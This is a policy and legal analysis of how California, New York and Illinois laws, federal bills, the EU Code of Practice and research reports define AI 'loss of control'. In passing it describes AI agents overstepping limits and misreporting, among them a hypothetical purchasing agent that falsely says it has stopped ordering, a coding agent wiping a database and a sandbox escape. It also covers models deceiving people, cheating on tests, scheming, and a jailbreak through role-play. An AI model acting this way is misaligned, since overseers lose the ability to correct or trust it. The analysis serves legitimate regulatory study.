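# How AI laws define loss of control, and why unplanned harmful behaviour is hard to specify

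## What a legal definition of loss of control has to do

In debates about AI policy, "loss of control" generally means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI companies to report certain dangerous events, including loss of control, but none of these laws defines the term. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would go further, up to letting the government switch a system off. Anyone who drafts such a law has to decide in advance which events count, which is hard because the most important events are unplanned and some have not yet been imagined.

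Drafters tend to write laws in response to the last incident that surprised them. In 2026, the draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) was dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed an intrusion that OpenAI later traced to its own models (Virtualization & Cloud Review, *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced*, 2026). The sponsors then cited the breach as an example of what their bill was for, although they had settled the draft before they knew of it. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that by late August another House member wanted to add language on containing models to a second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

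### The systems these laws cover

The laws are mostly about frontier models. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, start with the wider class of foundation models, which are general-purpose systems that take a lot of data and computing power to produce and that other companies can build into many products. Frontier models are the most capable of these. Since "most capable" is hard to enforce, legislators use the amount of computation in training as a proxy. *California SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later training by the developer. The company that trains such a model is the frontier developer and has most of the duties. Bommasani and colleagues call such thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", which seems about right.

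A frontier model consists largely of weights, which SB 53 defines as numbers that training adjusts and that help determine how inputs become outputs. Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line. In a payroll program, a programmer writes the rule for overtime, so if the overtime comes out wrong, somebody can find the faulty line. The developer of a frontier model chooses the data, the training method and the results to reward, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the weights until the outputs score well. The developer can train the model to stop when the user says stop, and can test whether it does, but there is no line containing that rule to check. The model can therefore behave in ways its designers didn't intend without anyone having made an identifiable mistake.

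This matters more when a model takes actions. CFO Dive quoted Representative Ted Lieu, who introduced the kill switch bill, describing the change as a move "from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions". An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little human direction between steps. A person reads a chatbot's bad answer before acting on it, but an agent may carry out a bad decision, such as a bank transfer, before anyone reviews it.

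Developers try to find such problems early through capability evaluations, in which they or outside experts give a model tasks to learn what it can do, including things it shouldn't do. They often run these tests in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to isolate the model from the outside world. Sandboxes can fail, and the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) said the models in the Hugging Face case escaped one.

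### What the definition is for

On its own, a definition of loss of control has no effect. It works inside a trigger, the set of conditions that, once met, starts a legal duty, and the same words can sit in very different triggers. The FRONTIER Act makes a good specimen because it contains most of them. (Its sponsors have since been revising it. In late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), they had not released a full new text, so the details here come from the July version.)

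The mildest use of a definition is to trigger a report. A frontier developer would have to notify an official in the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. One of the four kinds of event that qualify is "Loss of control of such model", with no further explanation. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains that governments want these reports so that they can step in before an incident grows into a catastrophe. Bommasani and colleagues stress that, over time, reports also show which harms arise in practice and where existing regulators lack the powers to deal with them.

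A definition can also determine what a developer must look for. The FRONTIER Act requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The developer must also send the government a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from its internal use of its models. If the drafters leave a kind of behaviour out of the definition of "catastrophic risk", no developer has to check for it.

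The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would instead bar companies from deploying an advanced system unless they take part in a federal testing programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations. The bill's long definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" only helps determine what the testers measure. The bill does not penalise a company whose model behaves that way in the tests.

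Finally, a legal definition helps determine who is liable. The FRONTIER Act sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for developers that breach its transparency and reporting duties, and each day counts as a separate violation. It would also make licensed auditors immune from claims for losses that result from a catastrophic risk in a model they had assessed, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. A wider definition of catastrophic risk would therefore let the government act in more cases, but it would also prevent victims from suing auditors in more cases.

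These uses tolerate very different amounts of vagueness. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary, confidential national hub for AI incident reports. It would probably sit in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets standards and does not punish anyone. The form would require as little as possible. They noted that no agreed definition of an AI safety incident existed and were content to accept a wide range of reports. That was the right choice for this kind of hub. If a company reports something trivial, an analyst reads and files it, and a pattern may first show up in these trivial reports.

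A definition this broad causes problems when it is the basis for a fine. The Senate bill's definition begins with a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which describes a chatbot that answers in English after a user asks for French. A testing programme can record this as one result among many. If it were grounds for a penalty, every developer would be in breach every day, and prosecutors would in effect choose whom to punish. Lawyers call such wording over-inclusive because it covers more cases than the law's purpose requires. Narrowing it brings the opposite fault, under-inclusive wording, which misses cases that the law should cover to achieve its purpose.

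Mandatory reporting falls between the two. Filing a report takes little effort, but under the FRONTIER Act failing to file one could cost a developer $1 million a day. A developer that has seen something odd must decide, under threat of that penalty, whether it was a "loss of control". Some developers will report everything, and officials will have to read it all because the bill requires the government to review every developer's report. Others will follow their lawyers' narrow reading of the term and report very little.

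### The parts of a definition

An invented case shows what a legal definition of loss of control consists of. An office supplies wholesaler uses an AI agent to reorder stock. The agent runs on a frontier model that another company trained. A manager types "stop ordering", and the agent replies that it has stopped. Over the next two hours it places eleven more orders, worth $40,000, until a technician cancels its access to the wholesaler's account.

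Whether this counts depends first on whose system it is. Two companies are behind the agent, and the FRONTIER Act requires the one that trained the model to report. The wholesaler, whose staff watched it happen, may report but doesn't have to. The AI Kill Switch Act instead uses training cost and revenue to decide which systems it covers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that training must have cost over $100 million at American cloud prices, and an operator that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill would therefore not cover an agent built on a cheaper model, whatever the agent did.

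The definition also has to specify which behaviour counts. The eleven orders may already have been in a queue when the instruction to stop arrived. The model may have treated "stop ordering" as referring only to the toner in the previous message. Or it may have generated a plan in which stopping meant missing a stock target, and the reassuring reply was part of that plan. A definition based on outward conduct, such as continuing to act after an instruction to stop, covers all three cases, whereas one based on evasion or deception covers only the third. Someone would then have to prove the evasion or deception from the logs of a system whose behaviour nobody programmed directly.

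A definition based on departure also needs a baseline, meaning the instruction, design or intention against which to judge what the system did. In the paper example, the baseline could be the manager's message, the wholesaler's standing order never to run out of paper, or the developer's rules for the model. The agent disobeyed the message but followed the standing order. The Senate bill lists several baselines (instructions or programming, rules, intended scope, and intended goals), and departure from any one of them is enough. An agent with two conflicting sets of instructions can therefore meet the definition whichever set it follows.

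The harm element is the part of a trigger that requires a stated injury or loss. In this case the loss is $40,000 of stationery, though the wholesaler can presumably sell some of it. California's law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The kill switch bill covers unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act has no harm element for loss of control, so the stationery case might qualify. A harm element makes a trigger easier to enforce, because deaths and dollars are easy to count, but it also means the duty begins only after the harm has occurred.

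A definition also has to account for whether the behaviour happens in a test. If the developer had run the same agent in a sandbox with imitation suppliers, the test would be meant to reveal whether it ignores the stop command, and a duty to report every such result might discourage testing. The AI Kill Switch Act therefore covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", as quoted by Broadband Breakfast (red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave). The FRONTIER Act has a much narrower exemption, which covers only deception of the developer during an evaluation designed to bring that deception out. An agent that escapes the sandbox and places real orders is harder to classify, because the event begins inside a test and ends outside it, as the Hugging Face intrusion did.

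Somebody also has to know that the incident happened. The wholesaler knew on Monday morning, but the developer may learn of it on Thursday from a complaint, or months later, or never. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. The federal 72-hour period arguably starts sooner, since a developer can have enough facts for a reasonable belief before anyone there has decided that an incident took place. Because both periods depend on what the developer knows, they slightly favour a company that does not look very hard for incidents.

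### An event that has happened and a risk that may arise

Investigators can establish the eleven orders from invoices and logs, and then argue about whether the statute's wording covers them. But much of AI law concerns things that have not happened, so the FRONTIER Act, like California's law, uses "critical safety incident" for events and "catastrophic risk" for risks. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things in that incident, such as evading the control of its developer or user.

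The risk from the purchasing agent is that the same model, when buying medicines for a chain of hospitals, will keep ordering after someone tells it to stop. That risk existed before Monday. The orders are evidence of it, though not strong evidence until someone finds out which explanation is true. In practice, the bill links incidents to risk by letting the government require a new assessment of one of the largest developers after a critical safety incident.

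Croxton and colleagues borrow a related distinction from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, between an AI incident and an AI hazard. Their reporting hub would collect reports of both confirmed harms and situations likely to cause harm. The hazard category is useful for cases such as a sandbox test in which the agent ignores the stop command, because the failure has actually occurred but nobody has lost any money.

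Whether a definition requires an event or only a risk matters most for the power to halt a system. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a covered incident, when officials could cite facts, possibly including casualties. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act is based on a risk that is "present or impending", so it could come before any harm. But the developer is likely to contest the judgement that such a risk exists, and the bill requires the Secretary to set out the factual basis and principal reasons in writing.

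The word "foreseeable" causes a further difficulty. It is reasonable in a duty to assess risk, since no developer can assess a danger that nobody could have foreseen. A duty to report events does not need that limit, because people can recognise a strange event once it has occurred. Yet the FRONTIER Act's list of incidents, like California's, includes harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is foreseeable by definition. On a literal reading, this item excludes a disaster that arrives by a wholly unforeseeable route. A court might ask only whether harm of that general kind was foreseeable. Otherwise the disaster has to qualify under another item, most likely "loss of control", which the drafters left undefined.

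## How researchers and the European Union define loss of control

Researchers and the European Union have written several definitions of loss of control that drafters of AI laws could borrow. They differ mainly on whether a temporary loss counts. Some cover only a loss that people may never reverse, while others arguably cover an agent that ignores its instructions for an afternoon.

### Whether people can regain control

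The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is a review of the evidence by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems ending up "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* keeps the first part of this definition but replaces the second with "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible".

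Under the 2025 wording, whether control has been lost depends on what people know. If engineers have no idea how to stop a runaway system, there is no clear path to regaining control, even if one of them finds a cheap fix the next morning. Under the 2026 wording, it depends on how costly recovery is, so this case would not count, even before the fix was found. The 2026 wording also covers cases that the 2025 wording might exclude. If the only way to stop a system is to cut the power to a region's data centres for a week, the path is clear, and a strict reader of the 2025 wording could conclude that nobody had lost control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had raised this doubt about the 2025 wording. The 2026 wording resolves it but gives no figure for "extremely costly".

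Because of the words "anyone's control", both versions also exclude a case in which a criminal steals a model and uses it for fraud. The developer has lost control of the model, but the criminal controls it.

Neither version mentions harm. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the 2026 definition on the grounds that it limits the field to catastrophic and existential risks, but the wording alone doesn't quite do that. An agent that copied itself onto a forgotten server where nobody could find it would be outside anyone's control, perhaps permanently, even if it did no harm there. The limit comes from the surrounding text of the 2026 report, which concentrates on particularly severe scenarios and separates them from the unwanted behaviour of present-day systems. (The report's assessment in February 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion, was that existing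 systems posed no immediate risk of this kind.) A statute that copied only the definition would lose that limit.

Gruetzemacher wants a high threshold for a practical reason. Governments need plans for containing a system when recovery would be extremely costly, including shutting down power supplies in the worst cases. If recovery is impossible, no plan will help afterwards, so governments have to act beforehand by making infrastructure harder for an AI system to take over.

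Researchers also disagree about whether people can lose control without a system misbehaving. The 2026 report concentrates on "active" loss of control, in which a system undermines oversight. It separately discusses "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda by an international group of scientists, includes both kinds and keeps the older phrase "no clear path to regaining control". A legal requirement for companies to report loss of control within 15 days would be hard to apply to the passive kind, because it does not happen on a particular day.

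### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues looked for a common definition of loss of control and found none. Some definitions require an AI system more intelligent than humans, or even a superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Some refer to control and others to oversight, although a person can oversee a system without being able to stop it. The definitions also differ on whether people can regain control. Older industries offered little help because they use the phrase in several senses. In aviation it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path or that a remote pilot can no longer command a drone, and in the nuclear industry it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source.

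They then reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions, including the Senate bill's and the 2025 Safety Report's. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the damage in dollars. Four of those 12 ended in human extinction, and the rest included pandemics, a war and failures of critical infrastructure.

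Using these scenarios, Stix and colleagues proposed three degrees of loss of control, based on severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. A bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. A strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, which in practice means human extinction. They put the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion. That is the inflation-adjusted value of the $1 billion in losses at which a 2011 U.S. government assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event.

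The wholesaler's $40,000 of stationery would be a deviation. An incident that Stix and colleagues mention, in which a coding agent wiped a production database after explicit instructions not to change anything, would presumably be one too. Whether a deviation is a loss of control at all is less clear. Stix and colleagues describe it as one of the degrees of loss of control, but they leave those words out of its name and worry about people "crying wolf" over events that fall short. None of their 12 scenarios is a deviation, since even the least damaging does about $30 billion of damage. The lowest degree therefore comes from a government accounting threshold rather than from the scenarios they collected.

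The scale has a different problem at the top. Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so an event on their graph can't score high on one and low on the other. But a future in which people survive and never regain control is less severe than extinction and just as permanent. Gruetzemacher counts such futures among the "impossible" scenarios, whereas the Apollo scheme excludes human disempowerment and has no obvious place for them. Stix and colleagues say their boundaries are inexact and invite better measures. Severity and persistence are still worth separating in a law, because a legislature may want one duty for events that do great damage and another for events that nobody can stop.

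### Control as a feedback loop

Most of these definitions specify when people have lost control without saying what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticises much of the existing work for this. Safety engineers have an account of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a method that engineers have used for decades in safety-critical industries.

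In this method, control is a loop. A controller, often a person, has a rule for choosing what to do and what engineers call a process model, which is a mental picture of the system's state. The controller acts on the system through an actuator and learns the result through a sensor. The system must stay within limits called safety constraints, and the controller has lost control when the system goes outside them.

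In the wholesaler's case, the manager is the controller, and the safety constraint is that the agent places no orders after an instruction to stop. The failure could be at any point in the loop:

- The manager's rule may be poor, for example because nobody has settled when to halt the agent.
- The actuator is the channel that carries the typed instruction, and it may have no effect on orders already in the queue.
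- The agent's reply serves as the sensor. It reported that ordering had stopped, which left the manager with a false process model.
- Delay can defeat a loop in which everything else works. Eleven orders in two hours is slow, and a faster agent could place thousands before anyone read the first confirmation.

Barrett and colleagues expect delay to be especially troublesome because AI systems can act much faster than the people in charge of them. They also stress that an AI system can cause a hazard while operating exactly as its developers trained it. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) give an example from December 2025 in *Signals in the Noise*. A coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug at Amazon's cloud business deleted and rebuilt the production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. They say the system was working as designed.

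The loop lets an investigator examine the whole arrangement around the model without having to prove what the model was aiming at. It also treats loss of control as an ordinary event that can end. It has a serious weakness as a legal test because somebody has to write down the safety constraints first, and behaviour that nobody foresaw may not breach any of them. Barrett and colleagues limit their analysis to a simple loop in which a human controls a system that contains AI. They leave out groups of interacting agents and leave open whether the method would work for systems far more capable than people.

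### The European definition

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". These include "loss of control over the model", according to a European Commission press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the fuller definition in its Safety and Security chapter. In the passage that Barrett and colleagues quote, loss of control means risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing any one of these abilities is enough, even temporarily, so a model that engineers can still switch off qualifies if they can no longer reliably direct it. Stix and colleagues conclude that the phrase arguably covers things that already happen, such as a model that cheats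 on a test to get a high score, or the agent that wiped the database. Neither example comes close to meeting the 2025 Safety Report's definition.

The word "losing", however, supports a narrower reading. People can lose only an ability they had, and nobody has ever been able to direct these models with complete reliability. A provider might therefore argue that nobody has lost control of a model that has always been erratic. The argument is somewhat strained, but the text does not rule it out.

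The Code then lists possible sources of such risks, including misalignment with human intent or values, deception, power-seeking, resistance to changes in the model's goals, self-replication, self-improvement, "self-reasoning", and the autonomous creation or improvement of other AI. These items differ in kind. Deception is a behaviour, self-replication is a capability, and "self-reasoning" might describe much of what current models do with a hard question. Such a mixed list would be alarming if it defined offences, but it does little harm in a duty to assess risk, because providers only use it to decide where to look.

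A provider that signs the Code must set up a framework for managing systemic risks. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation, explains that signatories must follow a multi-step process for each major decision, such as the release of a new model or a large training run. They begin by listing the systemic risks that the model might pose. Four categories require particular attention, including loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to the law firm BCLP, signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on the risks, their analysis of them and their measures against them before placing the model on the market. Signatories must also report "serious incidents", a separate category defined mostly by harm.

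The Code is voluntary. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting describe the chapter as a way to comply with part of the Act's obligations. The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks comes from the Act, so a provider that refuses to sign still has that duty and presumably has to show compliance by other means. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

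China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, also addresses loss of control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, see it as a sign of growing concern about loss of control in China. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies the framework as non-binding guidance.

### Two test cases

In the first test case, a developer has trained a chatbot not to explain how to pick a lock, but a user gets past this safeguard by telling it a long story about a locked-out grandmother. In the second, an agent escapes from its sandbox during a test and runs on an outside server for an hour without damaging anything, until an engineer notices and shuts it down.

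| Definition | Chatbot talked past a safeguard | Agent loose for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* (2025) | No | Only while nobody can see how to stop it |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | No |
| Stix and colleagues | A deviation at most | A deviation |
| Barrett and colleagues | Yes, if the refusal is a safety constraint | Yes, if staying in the sandbox is a safety constraint |
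| Code of Practice, European Commission | Arguably | Very probably, for that hour |

The chatbot is hard to classify. Bollinger and colleagues write that a chatbot that circumvents a guardrail is "technically a loss of control event", but they also exclude malicious use by people, and here a person got around the guardrail. The chatbot did what its user wanted, so the user was in control of it, though the developer was not. Counting such cases would also produce a very large number of events, since users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request.

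Whether the agent's escape counts as loss of control can depend on when somebody applies the definition. Forty minutes into the escape, engineers who have not found the server may see no clear path to regaining control, but twenty minutes later the path is obvious. Bollinger and colleagues also quote a definition from the Institute for Security and Technology, in which loss of control means that the operator can no longer "prevent or constrain undesired and unintended outcomes" or return the system to a previous safe state. For most of the hour the operator could not constrain the agent, but could evidently return it to a safe state in the end. The "or" between the two conditions makes it unclear whether failing one is enough to count as loss of control.

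A regulator would probably want to hear about this agent because it got through a barrier that the developer relied on, and the next escape may last longer than an hour. The 2026 Safety Report definition excludes this case because the engineer succeeded in containing the agent. A reporting duty that used this definition would begin only after attempts at containment had failed or become extremely expensive. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, point out that loss of control in this sense is fully observable only after the fact, when it may be too late to prevent irreversible harm. Officials might not be able to do much with a report filed at that stage.

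Such a definition also requires the developer to predict whether recovery is possible. Two days into an incident with a 72-hour reporting deadline, its engineers will nearly always have something left to try, so the company can honestly say that recovery is not impossible. It also has a strong incentive to say so, because filing the report would mean admitting that it does not know how to stop its product.

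The reports would also be too rare for anyone to learn much from them. Bollinger and colleagues describe a study in which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined more than 183,000 chatbot transcripts that users had shared publicly. The think tank identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming, roughly the covert pursuit of goals that the user did not set, between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose almost fivefold over that period. Presumably people could recover from all or nearly all of these incidents, so officials would have learned almost nothing about the increase from reports triggered only by permanent catastrophe.

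A high threshold makes more sense for emergency powers. Gruetzemacher is planning for measures as drastic as shutting down critical infrastructure, which no government should do to stop an agent that one engineer can switch off.

The Code's phrase would cause the opposite problem if a legislature moved it into a reporting duty backed by fines. Like the Senate bill's wording, it could cover any instruction that a model fails to follow. The words about shutting down a model would probably work best in such a duty, because a shutdown attempt either works or fails and a log usually records the time. But even those words would not cover the escaped agent if the engineer's first attempt to shut it down worked.

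## California, New York and Illinois: a reportable event that the law leaves undefined

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, but does not define "loss of control". New York has enacted the same wording, and Illinois modelled its law on the other two. Developers, regulators and judges will therefore have to work out what the term means.

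### The four reportable events

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
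- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to bring such deception out.

The same part of the law defines twelve terms, among them "affiliate" and "property", but not "control" or "loss of control". A separate chapter on whistleblowers also leaves loss of control undefined. Its own list of incidents covers foundation models generally and includes property damage when someone tampers with or steals weights.

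The law's yearly review is unlikely to supply the missing definition. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to only three definitions (frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer), all of which concern who has to comply.

### Who reports, to whom and by when

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
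| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours |
| Urgent cases | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Law takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

The New York deadlines come from IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, and the Illinois ones from Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date of the Illinois Act as a whole, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the main duties of large developers, including incident reporting, begin a year later.

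California and New York require every frontier developer to report, whatever its size. The civil penalties for failing to report apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller developer that doesn't report faces no civil penalty under these provisions.

A developer that learns a critical safety incident could very soon kill or seriously injure someone must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But a loss of control only becomes a critical safety incident once it has killed or injured someone. If a model has taken over the controls of a chemical plant and nobody is hurt yet, the loss-of-control item does not trigger the 24-hour deadline, although the deception item might.

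The developer will be the first to interpret the undefined phrase, because its report must explain why the event qualifies. Outsiders will learn little about how developers interpret it. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised and aggregated information, once a year from 2027. If a developer decides that an event was not a loss of control, it may file nothing. A court would probably have to interpret the phrase only if the Attorney General, who alone can seek the penalty, sued over a missing report.

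New York could settle the meaning sooner. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that the new office may adopt rules to implement the Act, and those rules could presumably define loss of control. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services a much smaller power, to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of its own.

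### Whether the three laws use the same words

New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes the amended New York law's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident as identical to California's. The New York wording that IRMI gives for loss of control and deception matches California's.

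California's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". However, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes New York's definition as also requiring that the evasion happen "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". If the law did require this, it would cover fewer cases of evasion than California's.

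The extra words are probably a slip. They belong to the deception item, where both states have them, and they would make the definition of catastrophic risk circular. Legislatures sometimes enact circular definitions, so a developer should check the official text before relying on either version. Gluck's comparison describes California's loss-of-control item as covering "loss of property", but the enacted text does not include this.

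The Illinois law appears to follow the same pattern. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says it is modelled substantially on the other two, and Davis Wright Tremaine reports the same exclusions from catastrophic risk, such as harm from already public information. Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, in the version its first chamber approved, uses California's wording for the items on weights and catastrophic risk, followed by an item on loss of control.

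### Three ways to read the phrase

Courts usually start by giving an undefined term its ordinary meaning. A driver who skids on ice has lost control of the car, even if she regains it ten metres later. On this reading, a brief loss counts, and nobody has to show that the model was pursuing an aim of its own. But the word "loss", like "losing" in the European Code, suggests that someone had control to begin with.

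A court could instead treat the phrase as a technical term and look to the experts. The law's findings give some support for this, since they list loss of control beside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks as a possible source of catastrophic risk. That grouping suggests the phrase means something severe, such as the *International AI Safety Report*'s description of systems outside anyone's control. But experts disagree about what the phrase means, and legislative staff used it far more loosely. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, uses it for models that do harm while no human overseer is directly controlling them. An AI agent works without direct human control most of the time, so nearly any harm it caused on its own would fit.

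The committee's examples are mild as well. In one, a program playing a boat-racing game drove in circles and hit other boats because this scored more points than finishing the race. In another, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with poor eyesight so that a worker it was trying to hire would solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website.

The court could instead borrow from the statute's own reference to evading the control of the "frontier developer or user", which specifies whose control matters. But legislators who use different words a few lines apart usually mean different things. "Evading" also describes something the model does, whereas a person can lose control because a command never arrived.

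### The readings applied to three cases

Each of these cases includes an injury or a death, since California's item does not apply without one.

Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing agent also directs robot forklifts in the warehouse. It does not respond to one stop command but obeys a second eight seconds later, and in those eight seconds a forklift breaks a worker's foot. In the ordinary sense of the term, the wholesaler lost control for eight seconds, so the event is reportable. It is not reportable under either version of the Safety Report's definition, because the wholesaler regained control almost at once. The committee's looser description probably covers it. If the test is evasion, the event is arguably reportable if the agent registered the first command and finished its delivery before stopping, but not if the command reached it late.

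In the second case, a thief copies a model's weights and uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, and a patient dies because her treatment is delayed. People might well say the developer had lost control of its model. The Safety Report's definition excludes the case because the thief is in control, and the committee's description excludes it too if the thief directs the attack closely. The model also did not evade anyone, since it followed the thief's instructions.

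The structure of the law gives a better reason to leave theft out of loss of control. The item on weights already covers unauthorised copying that results in death. If every theft were also a loss of control, that item would add only cases in which an intruder reads or alters the weights without stealing the model. Courts tend to avoid readings that leave a provision with so little effect. The developer has to report the death either way, so the reading matters less here than in the warehouse example.

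The hardest case is a model whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download. Suppose a clinic runs a copy on its own computers to handle repeat prescriptions, and the copy sends a patient a harmful dose. The clinic can switch the copy off, but the developer never could.

In ordinary speech, the developer gave control away rather than lost it. If a court read "loss" as the mere absence of control, every openly released model would be out of control from its release, and its developer would have to report every injury it learned the model had caused. The Safety Report's definition excludes the case because the clinic has control, while the committee's description includes it if nobody at the clinic was supervising. Under the evasion test, the developer has no control to evade, but the words "or user" mean that the clinic's control also counts. If the copy had ignored the clinic's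 instruction to cancel the prescription, the developer might have to report something that happened on a computer it had never seen.

Legislators knew about this problem. An earlier analysis from July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), acknowledges that open-weight models are not under their developer's control and that nobody can fully shut them down. Staff therefore narrowed a proposed duty to disclose shutdown capability so that it covered only developers that keep control of their models, and the final law dropped the duty. The same analysis records an objection from a coalition of trade groups, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, that a developer could not feasibly report incidents in systems that other companies ran. The enacted law has no exemption for open models. The only relief it gives is that the deadline starts when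 the developer discovers the incident.

The ordinary meaning of "loss of control" seems the best supported, provided that it refers to control by the people running the model. One broken foot is enough to satisfy California's harm element, and it would be odd to pair such a low requirement with a definition reserved for systems that humanity may never bring back under control. SB 53 also directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. A developer could fairly object that it should not face a $1 million penalty under a phrase whose meaning it could not have known beforehand. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, made a similar complaint in July 2025, warning that evasion of human control was an abstract risk "without clear technical criteria".

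### Whether an unforeseen disaster can be a "foreseeable" risk

A large enough disaster might be reportable without anyone having to interpret "loss of control", because harm from a catastrophic risk is an incident in its own right. The definition of catastrophic risk requires the model to do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
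- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", which seems to fit badly with a technology known for surprising its makers. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Under this item, harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk.
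2. A risk is catastrophic, in the law's sense, only if it is foreseeable.
3. Frontier models sometimes do harmful things that nobody foresaw.
4. If nobody foresaw a behaviour, the risk of it was not foreseeable.
5. Harm from such behaviour therefore does not count under this item, however many people it kills.

The first two premises follow from the text of the law, and the third is hard to dispute. The fourth is weak, because "foreseeable" normally means what a reasonable person in the developer's position could have expected, which includes many things the developer never thought about. The argument needs the stronger premise that nobody could have foreseen the behaviour.

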